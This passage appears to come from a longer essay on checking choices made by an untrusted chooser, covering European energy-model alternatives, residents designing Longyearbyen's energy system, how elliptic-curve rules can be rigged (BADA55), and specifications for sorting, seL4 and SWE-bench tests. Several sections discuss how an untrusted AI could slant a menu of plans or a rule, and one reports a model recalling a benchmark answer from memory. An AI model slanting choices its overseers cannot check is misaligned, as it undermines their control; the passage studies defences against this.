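In the example, an allowance of 1% raises the limit to 5,050, which permits up to 50 units of solar. An allowance of 2% permits any mixture. The allowance therefore sets both the most that planners will pay for a choice and how much freedom they give to whoever makes it.

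Linear models make the search easier. If two plans meet the conditions and stay within the cost limit, so does any blend of them. So once planners know the smallest and largest possible amounts of wind, they know that every amount in between is possible too.

### What Europe could build for a little more

*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) applies the method to Europe's electricity system. The model divides the continent into 100 areas and balances supply with demand every two hours for a year. The cheapest system without fossil fuels costs €246 billion a year. About 55% of its electricity comes from offshore wind, 24% from onshore wind and 16% from solar panels.

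They then allowed between 0.5% and 10% more, and searched for the smallest and largest possible amounts of each technology under three climate targets. Together with separate searches for individual countries, this produced 1,968 plans. An allowance of 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion a year, was enough to add or remove some 200 gigawatts of onshore wind. One gigawatt is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor. Larger allowances made more drastic changes possible:

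| Change to the cheapest fully renewable system | Allowance | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A third less solar capacity | 1% | €2.5 billion |
| No onshore wind | 4% | €10 billion |
| No offshore wind | 7.5% | €18 billion |
| No solar | 10% | €25 billion |

Europe couldn't make all these changes at once. The plans in the second and third rows each omit one kind of wind power but rely on the other, and every plan within 10% of the lowest cost includes at least one. Every such plan also needs some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement. Someone who saw only the cheapest plan couldn't tell which parts were necessary and which, like the onshore wind farms, Europe could replace at 4% extra cost.

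The searches for individual countries used a target of cutting emissions by 95%. Any one country could give up any one generation or storage technology and the total cost would stay within 5% of the lowest, provided its neighbours made up for it. Most such models minimise the total cost across all countries, and *Enabling agency* (2023) objects that this wrongly assumes the countries share a common goal. A government may have good reasons to refuse wind farms, but its refusal leaves the other countries with fewer options.

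Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022), in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, covered all of Europe's energy, including heating, transport and industry, and allowed no imports from outside Europe. They used penalties to find different designs. If the cheapest design has wind farms in Scotland, "wind in Scotland" receives a penalty, and the next search minimises the sum of the penalties within the cost limit. Each new design adds penalties of its own, so later searches move to other technologies and other places. With an allowance of 10%, they generated 441 designs, which varied widely:

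| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available biofuel from farm and forest residues that is used | 0% | 100% |
| Share of heat supplied by electricity | 4% | 100% |
| Share of road transport that is electric | 53% | 100% |
| Share of wind and solar output that goes to waste | 0% | 6% |
| Average country's electricity imports per year (billion kilowatt-hours) | 4 | 69 |

This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Bogdanov and colleagues described a carbon-neutral Europe with 32% wind and 62% solar, while Pleßmann and Blechinger arrived at 63% wind and 20% solar. Pickering and colleagues found that both mixes are possible. A government that had commissioned only one of the earlier studies might have thought its mix was the only one that would work.

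The choice narrows quickly once people insist on particular features. Using little biofuel, for example, means heating most buildings with electricity and charging cars when power is plentiful. Pickering and colleagues tracked nine measures, including storage, biofuel use and how evenly production is spread. At most four could be near their lowest values in the same design.

### What Britain built

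People may not want these alternatives enough to pay for them. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) used historical prices and demand to compare the cost of the electricity system Britain actually had from 1990 to 2014 with that of the cheapest system that could have supplied it. In her main calculation, which discounted future costs at 3.5% a year, the real system cost 16% more. Under other assumptions about costs, demand and discounting, it cost between 9% and 23% more.

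Much of the difference came from the "dash for gas" of the early 1990s, when companies quickly built many gas-fired power stations. The cheapest plan had fewer of these and more coal and nuclear plants. The regulator wanted new companies to enter a coal-dominated market, so it let the regional electricity companies pass the cost of power from the new gas plants on to their customers. It did this despite evidence that those plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. Here, at least, the authorities knowingly risked a higher cost for the sake of competition, which was not part of the model.

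But Britain didn't knowingly choose to pay all of the 9–23%, because the calculation used information that nobody had in 1990, such as the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008. It also left out climate policy and the costs of air pollution and nuclear waste, so later wind farms appear only as an extra cost. Up to 2004, the real system had cost only about 5% more than the cheapest plan.

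According to the main calculation, an allowance of 10% above the lowest cost would have been too small to include the system that Britain built. Trutnevyte generated 500 alternatives with an allowance of 23%, and their range of costs and emissions included Britain's. But she set that allowance after measuring how far Britain had departed from the cheapest plan, which planners can't do in advance.

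### Residents with five sliders

Longyearbyen, a town on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, has closed its coal power plant and now relies on diesel. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, calculated 56,050 possible energy systems for the town. In March 2024 they asked 126 residents, about 5% of the population, to design the one they wanted.

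Each resident moved five sliders to set spending on wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. A screen showed the effects on cost, prices, emissions, land use and the view, among other things. The program marked the cheapest design and blocked any combination that could not keep the town supplied. Residents could go up to 125% above the lowest cost, a much larger margin than in the European studies.

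The residents' typical spending on wind and imported fuel was fairly close to the cheapest design's, but most also spent considerable sums on solar power and hydrogen storage, which were too expensive to compete in that design. When asked afterwards what they had prioritised, 69% named emissions, 49% the system's vulnerability, 47% the price of electricity and 25% total cost. On every measure except the price of heat, residents who had prioritised it did better on average than those who had not. This suggests that people can use such a menu to get more of what they want, even in sessions that typically lasted 5 to 20 minutes.

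How much residents would pay is much less clear. The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest, but the median resident said a 15% increase was acceptable. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that some residents may not have expected to pay, because Norway already subsidises the town heavily.

The geometry of the sliders may also have contributed to the 91%. If cost rises steadily in every direction from the cheapest design, designs in the cheaper half of the cost range fill only (1/2)^5, or about 3%, of the space that five sliders cover. A resident who ignored cost would then almost always land in the expensive half. The 91% is therefore weak evidence that people would pay that much extra for solar panels and hydrogen.

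The researchers made some important choices before any resident used the sliders. They left out coal because of Norway's climate targets, and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big for the town. Some residents asked for coal, some asked for nuclear power, and others wanted to reduce consumption. Everyone also started from the same arbitrary design, which may have influenced their final designs.

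The measure of vulnerability is an even clearer case. It weighted dependence on imports at 50%, dependence on the weather at 20%, a lack of stored heat at 20% and complexity at 10%. Vågerö and colleagues took these factors from the town's transition plan but chose the weights themselves. Suppose a resident replaces wind power with imported fuel for a tenth of the town's energy, and nothing else changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the added imports raise vulnerability by 0.05 and the reduced dependence on the weather lowers it by 0.02, for a net rise of 0.03. If the researchers had swapped the weights for imports and weather, vulnerability would have fallen by 0.03. Residents who wanted a secure supply would then have seen imported fuel score better than wind on the screen.

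Planners can also use weights to score the alternatives, as with the flood schemes. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines the search for alternatives with multi-criteria decision analysis, a set of methods for judging options against several aims.

### Checking one plan or a menu

A single cheapest plan is easier to audit than a menu. In a linear model, a program can quickly confirm that no cheaper plan exists, whereas nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a proof is the shortest. In the region with wind and solar, for example, neither source costs less than 50 a unit and the region needs 100 units, so every plan costs at least 5,000. In larger models, the software that finds the cheapest plan can also produce a price for each condition, and these prices prove the minimum in the same way. An untrusted answerer could supply both the plan and the prices, and checking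 them would take only arithmetic.

The check applies only to the prices and conditions in the model, so the breeder reactors would have passed it. It also can't select a plan when several cost exactly the same. If wind and solar both cost 50, every mixture costs 5,000 and the planners still need a tie-break.

A menu lets people consider concerns left out of the model, such as the view of the ridge, but whoever compiles it can influence the result. Of the 441 European designs, 308 came from searches that used as little as possible of a particular technology. The number of designs that include a technology therefore depends on how the researchers searched and isn't evidence that the technology is a good choice. Pickering and colleagues also made a judgement when they defined the nine measures so that lower values are broadly preferable. They counted less electrification of heating and transport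 as an advantage because consumers would have to change less, but someone who wants to phase out fuel-burning boilers would count it as a drawback.

Pickering and colleagues published all 441 designs with an online tool for searching them. They write that academics are not in the best position to judge whether the model captures the trade-offs people really face.

An untrusted answerer could slant a selection of plans, as with the floodgates, but it is safer to accept the ends of each range from it. "How little onshore wind can Europe have if it pays at most 4% more?" has one correct answer, which a program can confirm in the same way as the lowest cost. The residents near the ridge could ask how much keeping it clear would add to the cost, learn that it would add 2%, and decide to require it. The cheapest plan that meets this requirement is all solar and costs 5,100. This is also a single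 answer that anyone can check.

Planners could repeat this as people discover what they care about. Vågerö and colleagues mention a proposal by Lombardi and Pfenninger to show people a first set of plans and then generate more like the ones they prefer. But people can add conditions only about things the model represents, and the Longyearbyen residents who wanted the town to use less energy had no slider for that.

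## Cryptographic curves: when the rule itself can be chosen

The Longyearbyen researchers could have made imported fuel look safer than wind by swapping two weights, but they had no evident reason to do so. Users of cryptography have worried more about who sets the rules. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, supplied some of the standard elliptic curves that protect internet traffic, and it could benefit from a flaw only it knew about. Critics therefore demanded that designers generate curves by a rule anyone could rerun, but a designer can also choose the rule.

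### What a curve's parameters are

An elliptic curve used in cryptography consists of an equation and a prime number p. A common form is

y² = x³ − 3x + b

where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and only remainders after division by p count. The parameters are p and the coefficients, here −3 and b. With p = 7 and b = 1, the solutions are (0, 1), (0, 6), (4, 2) and (4, 5). Mathematicians add one extra "point at infinity", which makes five points. Changing b to 3 gives six.

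A fixed procedure adds any two points to give a third. Suppose Alice and Bob start from a public point P. Alice picks a secret number m and sends mP, the sum of m copies of P. Bob picks a secret number n and sends nP. Both can then work out mnP and use it as a key. An eavesdropper sees mP and nP, and has to recover m or n.

The eavesdropper's task is easier if the number of points has only small factors, because it can be split into a smaller problem for each factor. Designers therefore want the number to be prime or nearly prime. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, tried a million values of b with a 68-digit prime. About one in 270 gave a prime number of points. About one in 31,000 also gave a prime number for the curve's *twist*, a companion curve that attackers can exploit when software fails to check the points it receives. That still leaves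 around 10^63 acceptable values of b.

Passing today's tests does not prove that a curve is safe. In 1998 and 1999, researchers published a fast attack on curves with exactly p points, and someone had already proposed such a curve for use, as Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, points out. Suppose a designer secretly knows of another weakness, which affects a fraction ε of the curves that pass. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the chance that at least one of N independent candidates has it:

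1 − (1 − ε)^N

If one curve in a million is weak, a designer who takes the first acceptable curve has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a weak one, but a designer who can choose among a million has a 63% chance of finding one. The public sees only a curve that passes every test. Because nearly everyone uses the same few standard curves, one bad choice could expose them all.

### Unexplained seeds

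In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published curves from the NSA, each with a string of 160 bits called a *seed*. Users could check that b came from the seed by running the seed through a hash function, a program that scrambles its input so that nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output. They would then confirm that b²c and −27 leave the same remainder when divided by p, where c is the scrambled number.

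This stops a designer from starting with a weak b and finding a seed to match, but not from trying seed after seed and publishing only one that gives a weak curve. The cryptographer Michael Scott made this objection in 1999, soon after NIST announced the curves. An industry standard that used the same method claimed that the check proved the parameters were random, but according to SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a web page on how designers generate curves, it proves only that they came out of the hash function.

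Bernstein and colleagues showed how little computing time the search takes. They had no secret weakness to plant, so they looked instead for a harmless marker, a curve whose b began with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that uses the digits 0–9 and A–F. Only one value in 4.3 billion does. With 41 graphics cards, each testing 170 million seeds a second, they found a 256-bit curve within seven hours, enough time to test about 175 trillion seeds. They sped up the search by replacing NIST's hash function and formula, but the same attack works on NIST's procedure.

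Nobody has shown that the NSA did this, and Bernstein and colleagues make no claim about whether anyone has sabotaged a curve. There are conflicting accounts of where the seeds came from. One standard said the designers had repeatedly picked random seeds until a curve passed. Solinas, who supplied the curve P-256 from the NSA, later claimed to have made the seeds by hashing a humorous message. Bernstein observes that a designer could have searched for a weak curve either way, by trying many seeds or many messages.

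### Seeds from π and e

Scott had suggested taking b from the digits of π and counting upwards until the curve passed. In 2005 the German consortium Brainpool did something similar, deriving its primes from π and its coefficients from e, the base of natural logarithms. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", because the designer cannot have tampered with their digits.

To generate a curve, Brainpool takes 160 bits of e as the first seed, hashes it to get one coefficient, and hashes a later seed to get the other. If the curve fails a test, the procedure moves on to the next seed. Anyone should be able to repeat these steps and get the same curve.

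However, Brainpool's published procedure produces only the largest of its seven published curves, according to BADA55 Crypto's *Brainpool curves* (2017), a page on the website for Bernstein and colleagues' study. A procedure that produces all seven appeared in 2010. Bernstein and colleagues were surprised by the mismatch and found no mention of it on Brainpool's web pages or in its later documents. They suggest that the public may never have tried to verify the curves, in which case the reproducible rule protected nobody.

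Brainpool's rule also made its curves slower to use. To avoid a patent, it prohibited primes of a special form, including those close to a power of 2, which make arithmetic faster. Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, estimate that this makes the basic arithmetic about half as fast. They know of no attempt to enforce the patent, which expired in 2011.

### A million innocent-looking rules

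Bernstein and colleagues then designed their own curve, with a rule that sounds at least as careful as Brainpool's. The rule uses the newest standard hash function at its highest security level, an existing NIST prime, and a seed of the usual 160 bits. The seed is a 32-bit counter followed by digits of cos(1), chosen because earlier designers had used e, π and sin(1). The second seed is the first with every bit flipped, so the two differ as much as possible. The counter starts at zero and increases until a curve passes all the tests, including the one for the twist.

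It stops at 184, and the first coefficient of the resulting curve contains the string BADA55.

The researchers had decided on that string beforehand and then searched for a rule that would produce it. In the first version of the study, from 2014, Bernstein and colleagues listed the options they combined:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting constant, and how to turn it into a number between 0 and 1 | 73 |
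| Hash function | 10 |
| Length of the seed | 6 |
| Order in which to store the seed's bytes | 2 |
| Length of the counter | 5 |
| Counter at the beginning or the end | 2 |
| Cut off the constant's extra digits or round them | 2 |
| Which coefficient comes first, and how to get the second seed | 8 |

Multiplying these numbers gives 1,401,600 combinations, although some produce the same rule. The 73 starting values came from only 17 constants, such as √2 and the golden ratio, together with their reciprocals. Each option is also easy to justify. A designer can defend an old hash function by pointing out that Brainpool used it, or a new one by pointing out that it is more secure.

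For each rule, the researchers searched the seeds for BADA55 and checked whether the matching curve passed the public tests. If it did, they reran the rule from the beginning to make sure it did not stop at an earlier seed that gave an acceptable curve. The search took a few hours on a computer cluster.

They also published a second rule, which starts from e and gives another curve containing BADA55, to reassure readers that they had chosen the string in advance. With only one such curve, they could have generated a few curves, noticed an amusing string in one, and pretended it had been the target all along.

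The weakest part of the count is its assumption about which rules the public would accept. The researchers extrapolated from constants and methods that had met no objection before, instead of surveying people systematically. But even if the public rejected nine rules in ten, a designer would have over 100,000 left. The researchers also report that people who see a single rule find it very hard to imagine how many others were possible.

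### One in 131,000 or one in a million

How much the demonstration proved was disputed. In a statement reproduced on the blog Financial Cryptography, the researchers had said that rules like Brainpool's do not stop an attacker from producing a curve with a "one-in-a-million weakness". Perrin (2014) replied in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the property the researchers had forced into the curve was more common, at roughly 1 in 2^17, or 1 in 131,000.

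Perrin was right about the property. The six hexadecimal digits BADA55 have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of appearing at any given position in the coefficient, but there are 123 possible positions, so the chance that they appear somewhere is about 1 in 136,000.

The one-in-a-million figure is a reasonable estimate of what the method could do. BADA55 Crypto's *New VPR curves* (2015) puts the number of curves generated at about 2^20, or 1.05 million. One would expect about eight of them to contain BADA55, and the researchers found several. For a property as rare as 1 in 2^20, the chance of finding at least one example would have been about 63%. The 2015 version of the study also estimates that varying the prime and the form of the equation as well would provide over a billion rules.

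### Taking the smallest number that works

SafeCurves calls a method of generating curves *rigid* if it limits how many curves the designer could have produced. In a fully rigid method, the designer explains every step, typically by taking the first or smallest parameters that meet stated criteria. One example is Bernstein's own Curve25519:

y² = x³ + 486662x² + x, with p = 2^255 − 19

The prime makes arithmetic fast because it is very close to a power of 2, closer than the nearby alternatives. The form of the equation allows very fast key exchange. The coefficient, 486662, is the smallest positive value that meets the remaining speed and security criteria.

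One of those criteria requires certain primes to be above 2^252, which excludes two smaller coefficients, 358990 and 464586. SafeCurves gives a security reason for it. Even if Bernstein added the criterion to skip those two, doing so would only have given him a choice among three curves. He says he controlled only the security level and the details of the criteria. He is not a neutral judge of his own curve, and he and Lange run SafeCurves, but anyone can repeat the search.

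"Smallest" still leaves room for choice, partly because, like "shortest", it depends on how one writes the answer. Researchers including a team at Microsoft had proposed curves with minimal coefficients in 2014, and an accompanying document claimed that the process offered no opportunities for manipulation. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that a designer could justify 294,912 versions of such a rule:

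4 security levels × 8 prime sizes × 8 prime shapes × 2 remainders of the prime after division by 4 × 2 meanings of "first" × 24 curve types × 3 twist conditions × 2 orders of search × 2 limits on the number of points

A designer can fix the prime and take the first coefficient that works, or fix the coefficient and take the first prime that works. Both methods are systematic and can look innocent, but they almost always give different curves.

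Insisting on the fastest curve removes most of this freedom. The researchers estimated that fewer than 80 primes would be competitive and allowed 12 sets of security criteria, which makes fewer than 960 curves. Assuming that all the candidates are different and independent, these are the chances that a designer could find a curve with a one-in-a-million weakness:

| Rule the public accepts | Curves to choose from | Chance of finding a weak one |
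|---|---|---|
| Any hashed seed | As many as the designer can afford to test | Almost certain |
| Seeds from natural constants | About 1.05 million tried | 65% |
| Smallest parameters | 294,912 | 26% |
| Fastest curve | Fewer than 960 | Less than 0.1% |

A rule based on performance is harder to manipulate because other people can prove the designer wrong. If a designer claims that a curve is the fastest, a rival can publish a faster one, along with software for anyone to test. By contrast, nobody can show that cos(1) is a worse starting constant than sin(1). A designer who wants a different prime might argue that it makes square roots simpler, but users who demand top speed will reject it if it is slower overall.

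The designer still has some freedom. If one curve is faster on phones and another on servers, the designer can choose how much weight to give each machine, as with the choice of machine in matrix multiplication. The designer can also argue for a slightly higher security level that happens to exclude a rival. Perrin thought fully rigid methods left only a few arbitrary choices, but asked whether rigidity would "dissolve in debates about target platforms". Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that left just one curve.

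### What rigidity cost

Curve25519 does not seem to have lost any speed by being rigid, since the rule for choosing it was based mostly on speed. By 2015, programs by 23 authors had used it to set speed records on devices ranging from small microcontrollers to graphics chips.

The possible loss of security is harder to judge. A curve with a simple prime and a small coefficient might have a weakness that a random curve lacks. SafeCurves argues that there is no basis for guessing which kind an unknown attack would affect. Random parameters are not automatically safer, because most random curves fail the public tests.

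Performance can also be a bad guide if experts misjudge it. SafeCurves reports that essentially all the efficiency-related decisions in several older standards were suboptimal, and that some were bad for security. Even honest designers who followed those standards exactly would have produced the same inferior curves.

Most cryptographic applications now rely on elliptic curves, according to Bernstein and Lange. In 2015 an internet standards group appeared to have agreed on curves with secure twists. In 2019 NIST said it knew of no successful attacks on correct implementations of its curves. Its 2023 standard discourages curves over binary fields, a more complicated type that made up ten of NIST's original fifteen curves.

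Programmers often fail to check that the points they receive are on the curve. Between 2015 and 2023, researchers announced a series of vulnerabilities, in Bluetooth and the widely used OpenSSL software among others, that let attackers learn secret keys by sending points that were not on the curve. A secure twist helps protect against this mistake, so making it one of the criteria may have mattered more in practice than the defence against secretly weak curves. A large enough quantum computer would break all these curves, whatever rule produced them.

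### From curves to bridges

Rigidity works for curves partly because the weakness it guards against is assumed to be rare. Someone writing the rule for choosing a bridge may want a much more common outcome, such as a win for a particular supplier. If ten suppliers are equally likely to win under any given rule, a writer who can choose among ten independent rules has a 65% chance of finding one that picks their preferred supplier. With 44 rules, the chance is 99%. Limiting the writer to 960 choices makes it hard to plant a secret weakness in a curve, but 960 would be far too many to prevent favouritism in choosing a bridge.

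The writer of a bridge rule could easily have more than 960 options to choose from. The rule might depend on ten decisions, such as the bridge's expected lifetime, the traffic forecast and the value of a good view. If each decision had four defensible settings, there would be 4^10 possible rules, again about a million.

However, many of those rules would probably select the same bridge, whereas different curve rules usually give different curves. The city can therefore check how much its choice of rule matters by publishing the reasonable alternatives and running them all. If nearly all of them select the same bridge, it hardly matters who chose the settings. Otherwise, people can see which settings change the result and argue about those.

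Fixing the rule in advance also works better for bridges than for curves. A curve designer can test a million rules in private and announce the one that gives the desired result, but a city can publish its rule before any firm has submitted a design to test it on. This fails if whoever writes the rule can predict the designs, or if the same untrusted AI writes both the rule and the designs.

The defence that made "fastest" hard to abuse works only partly when quality has several dimensions, because a challenger can then settle the matter by measurement only with a design that is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The marsh in the flood example beats the basin in this way, so no choice of weights could make the basin the better option. But the wall is more likely than the marsh to keep the town dry, so a council that wanted the wall could still choose weights that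 justified it.

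## Verified software: specifying until one program remains

A city that distrusts every rule for choosing a bridge design could instead add conditions until only one design meets them all. Programmers have more experience with this approach than bridge builders, because they can write a specification in logic and prove that a program meets it for every possible input.

Sorting a list shows how the conditions build up. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the right answer is 1, 3, 3, but an empty list also satisfies a specification that requires only ascending order.

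| Conditions on the output | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 7, 7, 7 |
| In order, same length, same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | None |

For plain numbers, the last specification allows exactly one valid output for each input without a tie-break, so a hostile answerer can no more influence the output than change the 100th prime.

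But many programs produce that output. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. For a million numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. A limit on comparisons would exclude insertion sort but still allow endless versions of merge sort. Renaming a variable changes a program's text but not its behaviour, so no condition on behaviour can reduce the valid programs to one. A writer who insists on a single text has to break the tie with a rule about the text, such as choosing the shortest.

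*Designing Specifications*, a text on programming, distinguishes whether a specification defines a single output for each input from how many implementations it allows.

Even the output is no longer unique when the items are records instead of numbers. If a school sorts fifty applications by priority class and all fifty are in the same class, all of the roughly 3 × 10^64 possible orders are valid. The usual extra condition is *stability*, which means that records with equal keys stay in their original order. Whoever arranged the input then decides which of the tied applicants come first, for example by listing them by application date or by surname.

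### Ten decisions for a thousand designs

Each yes-or-no question at best halves the number of designs left. Nine questions can separate at most 512 designs and ten at most 1,024, so telling a thousand designs apart takes at least ten questions.

A single condition can remove far more than half of the remaining designs. "The deck must be aluminium" might leave only one. But a writer who could have chosen any of a thousand such conditions, each fitting a different design, has made in one step the same choice as ten conditions that each halve the options. Overlapping conditions remove fewer designs; for example, requiring steel removes nothing once the city has required a steel arch.

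Somebody has to choose each condition, and it is hard to choose well before seeing the designs. If each of the thousand designs has an even chance of meeting each of ten conditions, independently of the rest, there is a 38% chance that none meets all ten, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and about a 26% chance that several do. To be sure that exactly one does, the writer would have to adjust the conditions after seeing the designs, and could then favour one of them, much as a designer of cryptographic curves could favour a curve by choosing among rules.

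The asker may also run out of preferences before only one design remains. If only four of the ten conditions express something the asker wants, those four leave about 63 designs, and the other six just reduce the number to one. Suppose the usefulness of those 63 is still spread evenly between 0 and 100. A loyal answerer free to choose among them would pick a design with a usefulness of about 98 on average, while the six arbitrary conditions would leave one with an average of about 50. The random conditions in Christiano's faster procedure were arbitrary in the same way.

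In this example, narrowing the options to one takes many more conditions for a program than for a bridge. If one line in ten of an 8,700-line program can freely be written in either of two equally valid ways, there are 2^870 valid programs, and selecting one takes at least 870 yes-or-no decisions.

### Conditions that describe a solution

Meyer (1985) listed seven common faults in specifications. One is *overspecification*, where the text describes a feature of a possible solution instead of a feature of the problem. "Use merge sort" is an example if the asker only needs a fast result. Another is *silence*, where the text omits a feature of the problem.

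The two can easily occur together, because a writer can describe one solution in detail and still forget part of the problem. A bridge specification that fixes the bolt spacing may not mention a walkway for inspectors. A longer text does not necessarily help. According to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of Meyer's article, he found six of the seven faults in a revised description of a text-formatting task. The revision was longer than the original and clarified some points, but it introduced new ambiguities.

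### A verified operating-system kernel

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that a small kernel written in C does only what its specification permits. They wrote two specifications, one for what the kernel does and a more detailed one for how.

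| Part | Lines | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Detailed specification | 13,000 | About 2 person-years for the program that generates it |
| Kernel in C | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Proof, with supporting libraries | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |

The abstract specification is about a third as long as the C code, which would take 15,000 lines in the same notation. The proof has 23 lines for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. The group says the proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines by 2015 as it added features and proved more properties. The original proof did not cover 1,200 lines of C that start the system or the parts written in assembly language.

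Nobody has to read those pages to trust them, because the software that checked the proof can also write it out in a form that a small, independent program can check. An untrusted answerer could therefore supply both the kernel and the proof. The asker would still have to read the abstract specification and decide whether it describes the right kernel.

The abstract specification leaves some important matters open. It allows the *scheduler*, which decides which program gets the processor next, to pick any program that is ready to run or to leave the processor idle. A scheduler that always idles would satisfy it, just as an empty list counts as sorted, and so would one that never ran a particular program. The detailed specification requires the scheduler to go by priority and to rotate among programs of equal priority. The processor then can't idle while a program is ready to run, but a low-priority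 program may still never run if higher-priority programs are always ready. Klein and colleagues left the choice open on purpose so that they could make it at the lower level, but someone who read only the abstract specification would not know what they had chosen.

Even the detailed specification does not determine the C code. The researchers could have made the proof easier by translating their generating program into C automatically, but they rewrote it by hand because automatic translation would have lost most of the opportunities to tune it for speed. In their tests, a tuned version of seL4 passed a message from one program to another in 224 processor cycles, though the proof did not yet cover the tuned code. A comparable kernel took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly and 756 with untuned C. This comparison only indirectly measures how much a single prescribed translation would have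 slowed seL4, but it suggests that the slowdown could have been large.

Leaving details open also made the kernel easier to change. Repairing the proof took little work when programmers altered low-level code without affecting its visible behaviour. Adding a new kind of permission changed less than 5% of the code but affected many of the properties already proved, and that repair took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

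The specifications contained many errors. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation where the team worked, list about 150 bugs in the specification and another 150 in the design. Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed 144 more. Klein and colleagues concede that such a proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification, but they argue that the specification is easier to reason about because it is shorter and simpler. A proof can expose a specification that contradicts itself or requires something the program cannot do, but not one that consistently describes something the user doesn't want.

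### When the specification is already a program

A familiar objection to very detailed specifications is that writing one amounts to writing the program. If a specification fixes the output for every input, and a computer can check outputs against it, the computer can follow it by trying possible outputs until one passes. Sorting ten different numbers this way means trying up to 3,628,800 orders, and sorting twenty means trying up to about 2.4 × 10^18. The sorting specification is therefore already a program, though one far too slow to be useful. If the writer also describes a fast method, the answerer has little to do except copy it out. The detailed specification of seL4 came from a working program, which the team ran on simulated hardware before anyone had finished the proof.

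This limits what an asker can gain from an untrusted AI by specifying more, because the asker has to make every decision taken away from the AI. The AI can still find a better way to do what the asker has fully described, as Massalin's superoptimizer did for existing code.

But a good specification also contains information that a program lacks. Course slides from the University of Washington (2022) point out that code doesn't show which details of its behaviour are essential and which are incidental. If a sorting program happens to keep equal records in their original order, nobody can tell from the code whether users may rely on that order or whether the next programmer can safely change it. A specification can settle this by requiring the original order or by allowing any order among equal records. So it can be precise about everything that matters while leaving out much of the detail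 a program needs.

The hard part of writing a specification is knowing which properties matter. Consider a program that compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but an attacker who can time it precisely learns how many letters matched before it stopped, and can find an eight-letter password in at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. A specification writer who left the running time open because it seemed harmless would have made a serious mistake. But fixing the exact running time of a program that sorts holiday photos would rule out every faster method for no benefit.

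A proof can't show that a specification fits its purpose. *Specifications are necessarily informal* argues that a specification has to connect a formal program with an informal purpose, and that people can support this connection only by informal reasoning.

### Correct answers that failed the tests

Most programmers test their programs instead of proving them correct, and Computer Things, a newsletter on software, argues that tests can serve as specifications. Over-specification can then be measured by looking for correct programs that fail the tests.

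SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model reads a report of a fault or a missing feature and changes the project's code. The model then has to pass tests that it has not seen. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presented an audit of 138 of these problems. They were the ones that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they made up 27.6% of the set. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

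| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the solution that the description does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for all 500. If the other 362 had no faults, the share for the whole set would be 16%, and the first row's share would be 10%.

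The first row is over-specification in Meyer's sense. In one problem, a user wanted a tool that draws diagrams of programs to take account of *type hints*, programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The original solution included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. A solution that gives its helper another name fails before the tests check any diagrams. The original solution became the canonical answer, although nobody had intended to require it.

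The second row involves a different mistake. A function in a mathematics library missed a solution equal to zero, and the task was to fix this. But the original programmer had addressed two other reports about the function at the same time, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two. The extra requirements may be reasonable, so the remedy is to add them to the description, whereas the remedy for `get_annotation` is to remove it from the tests.

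When the canonical answer is hidden, a model that has seen it before has an advantage over one that is only good at programming. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

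OpenAI had some interest in blaming the tests for its own models' failures, but the projects are public, so anyone can check the examples, and OpenAI later criticised SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of that benchmark's 731 public problems. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others were so loose that incomplete solutions passed, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the problems. According to OpenAI, this happens because programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

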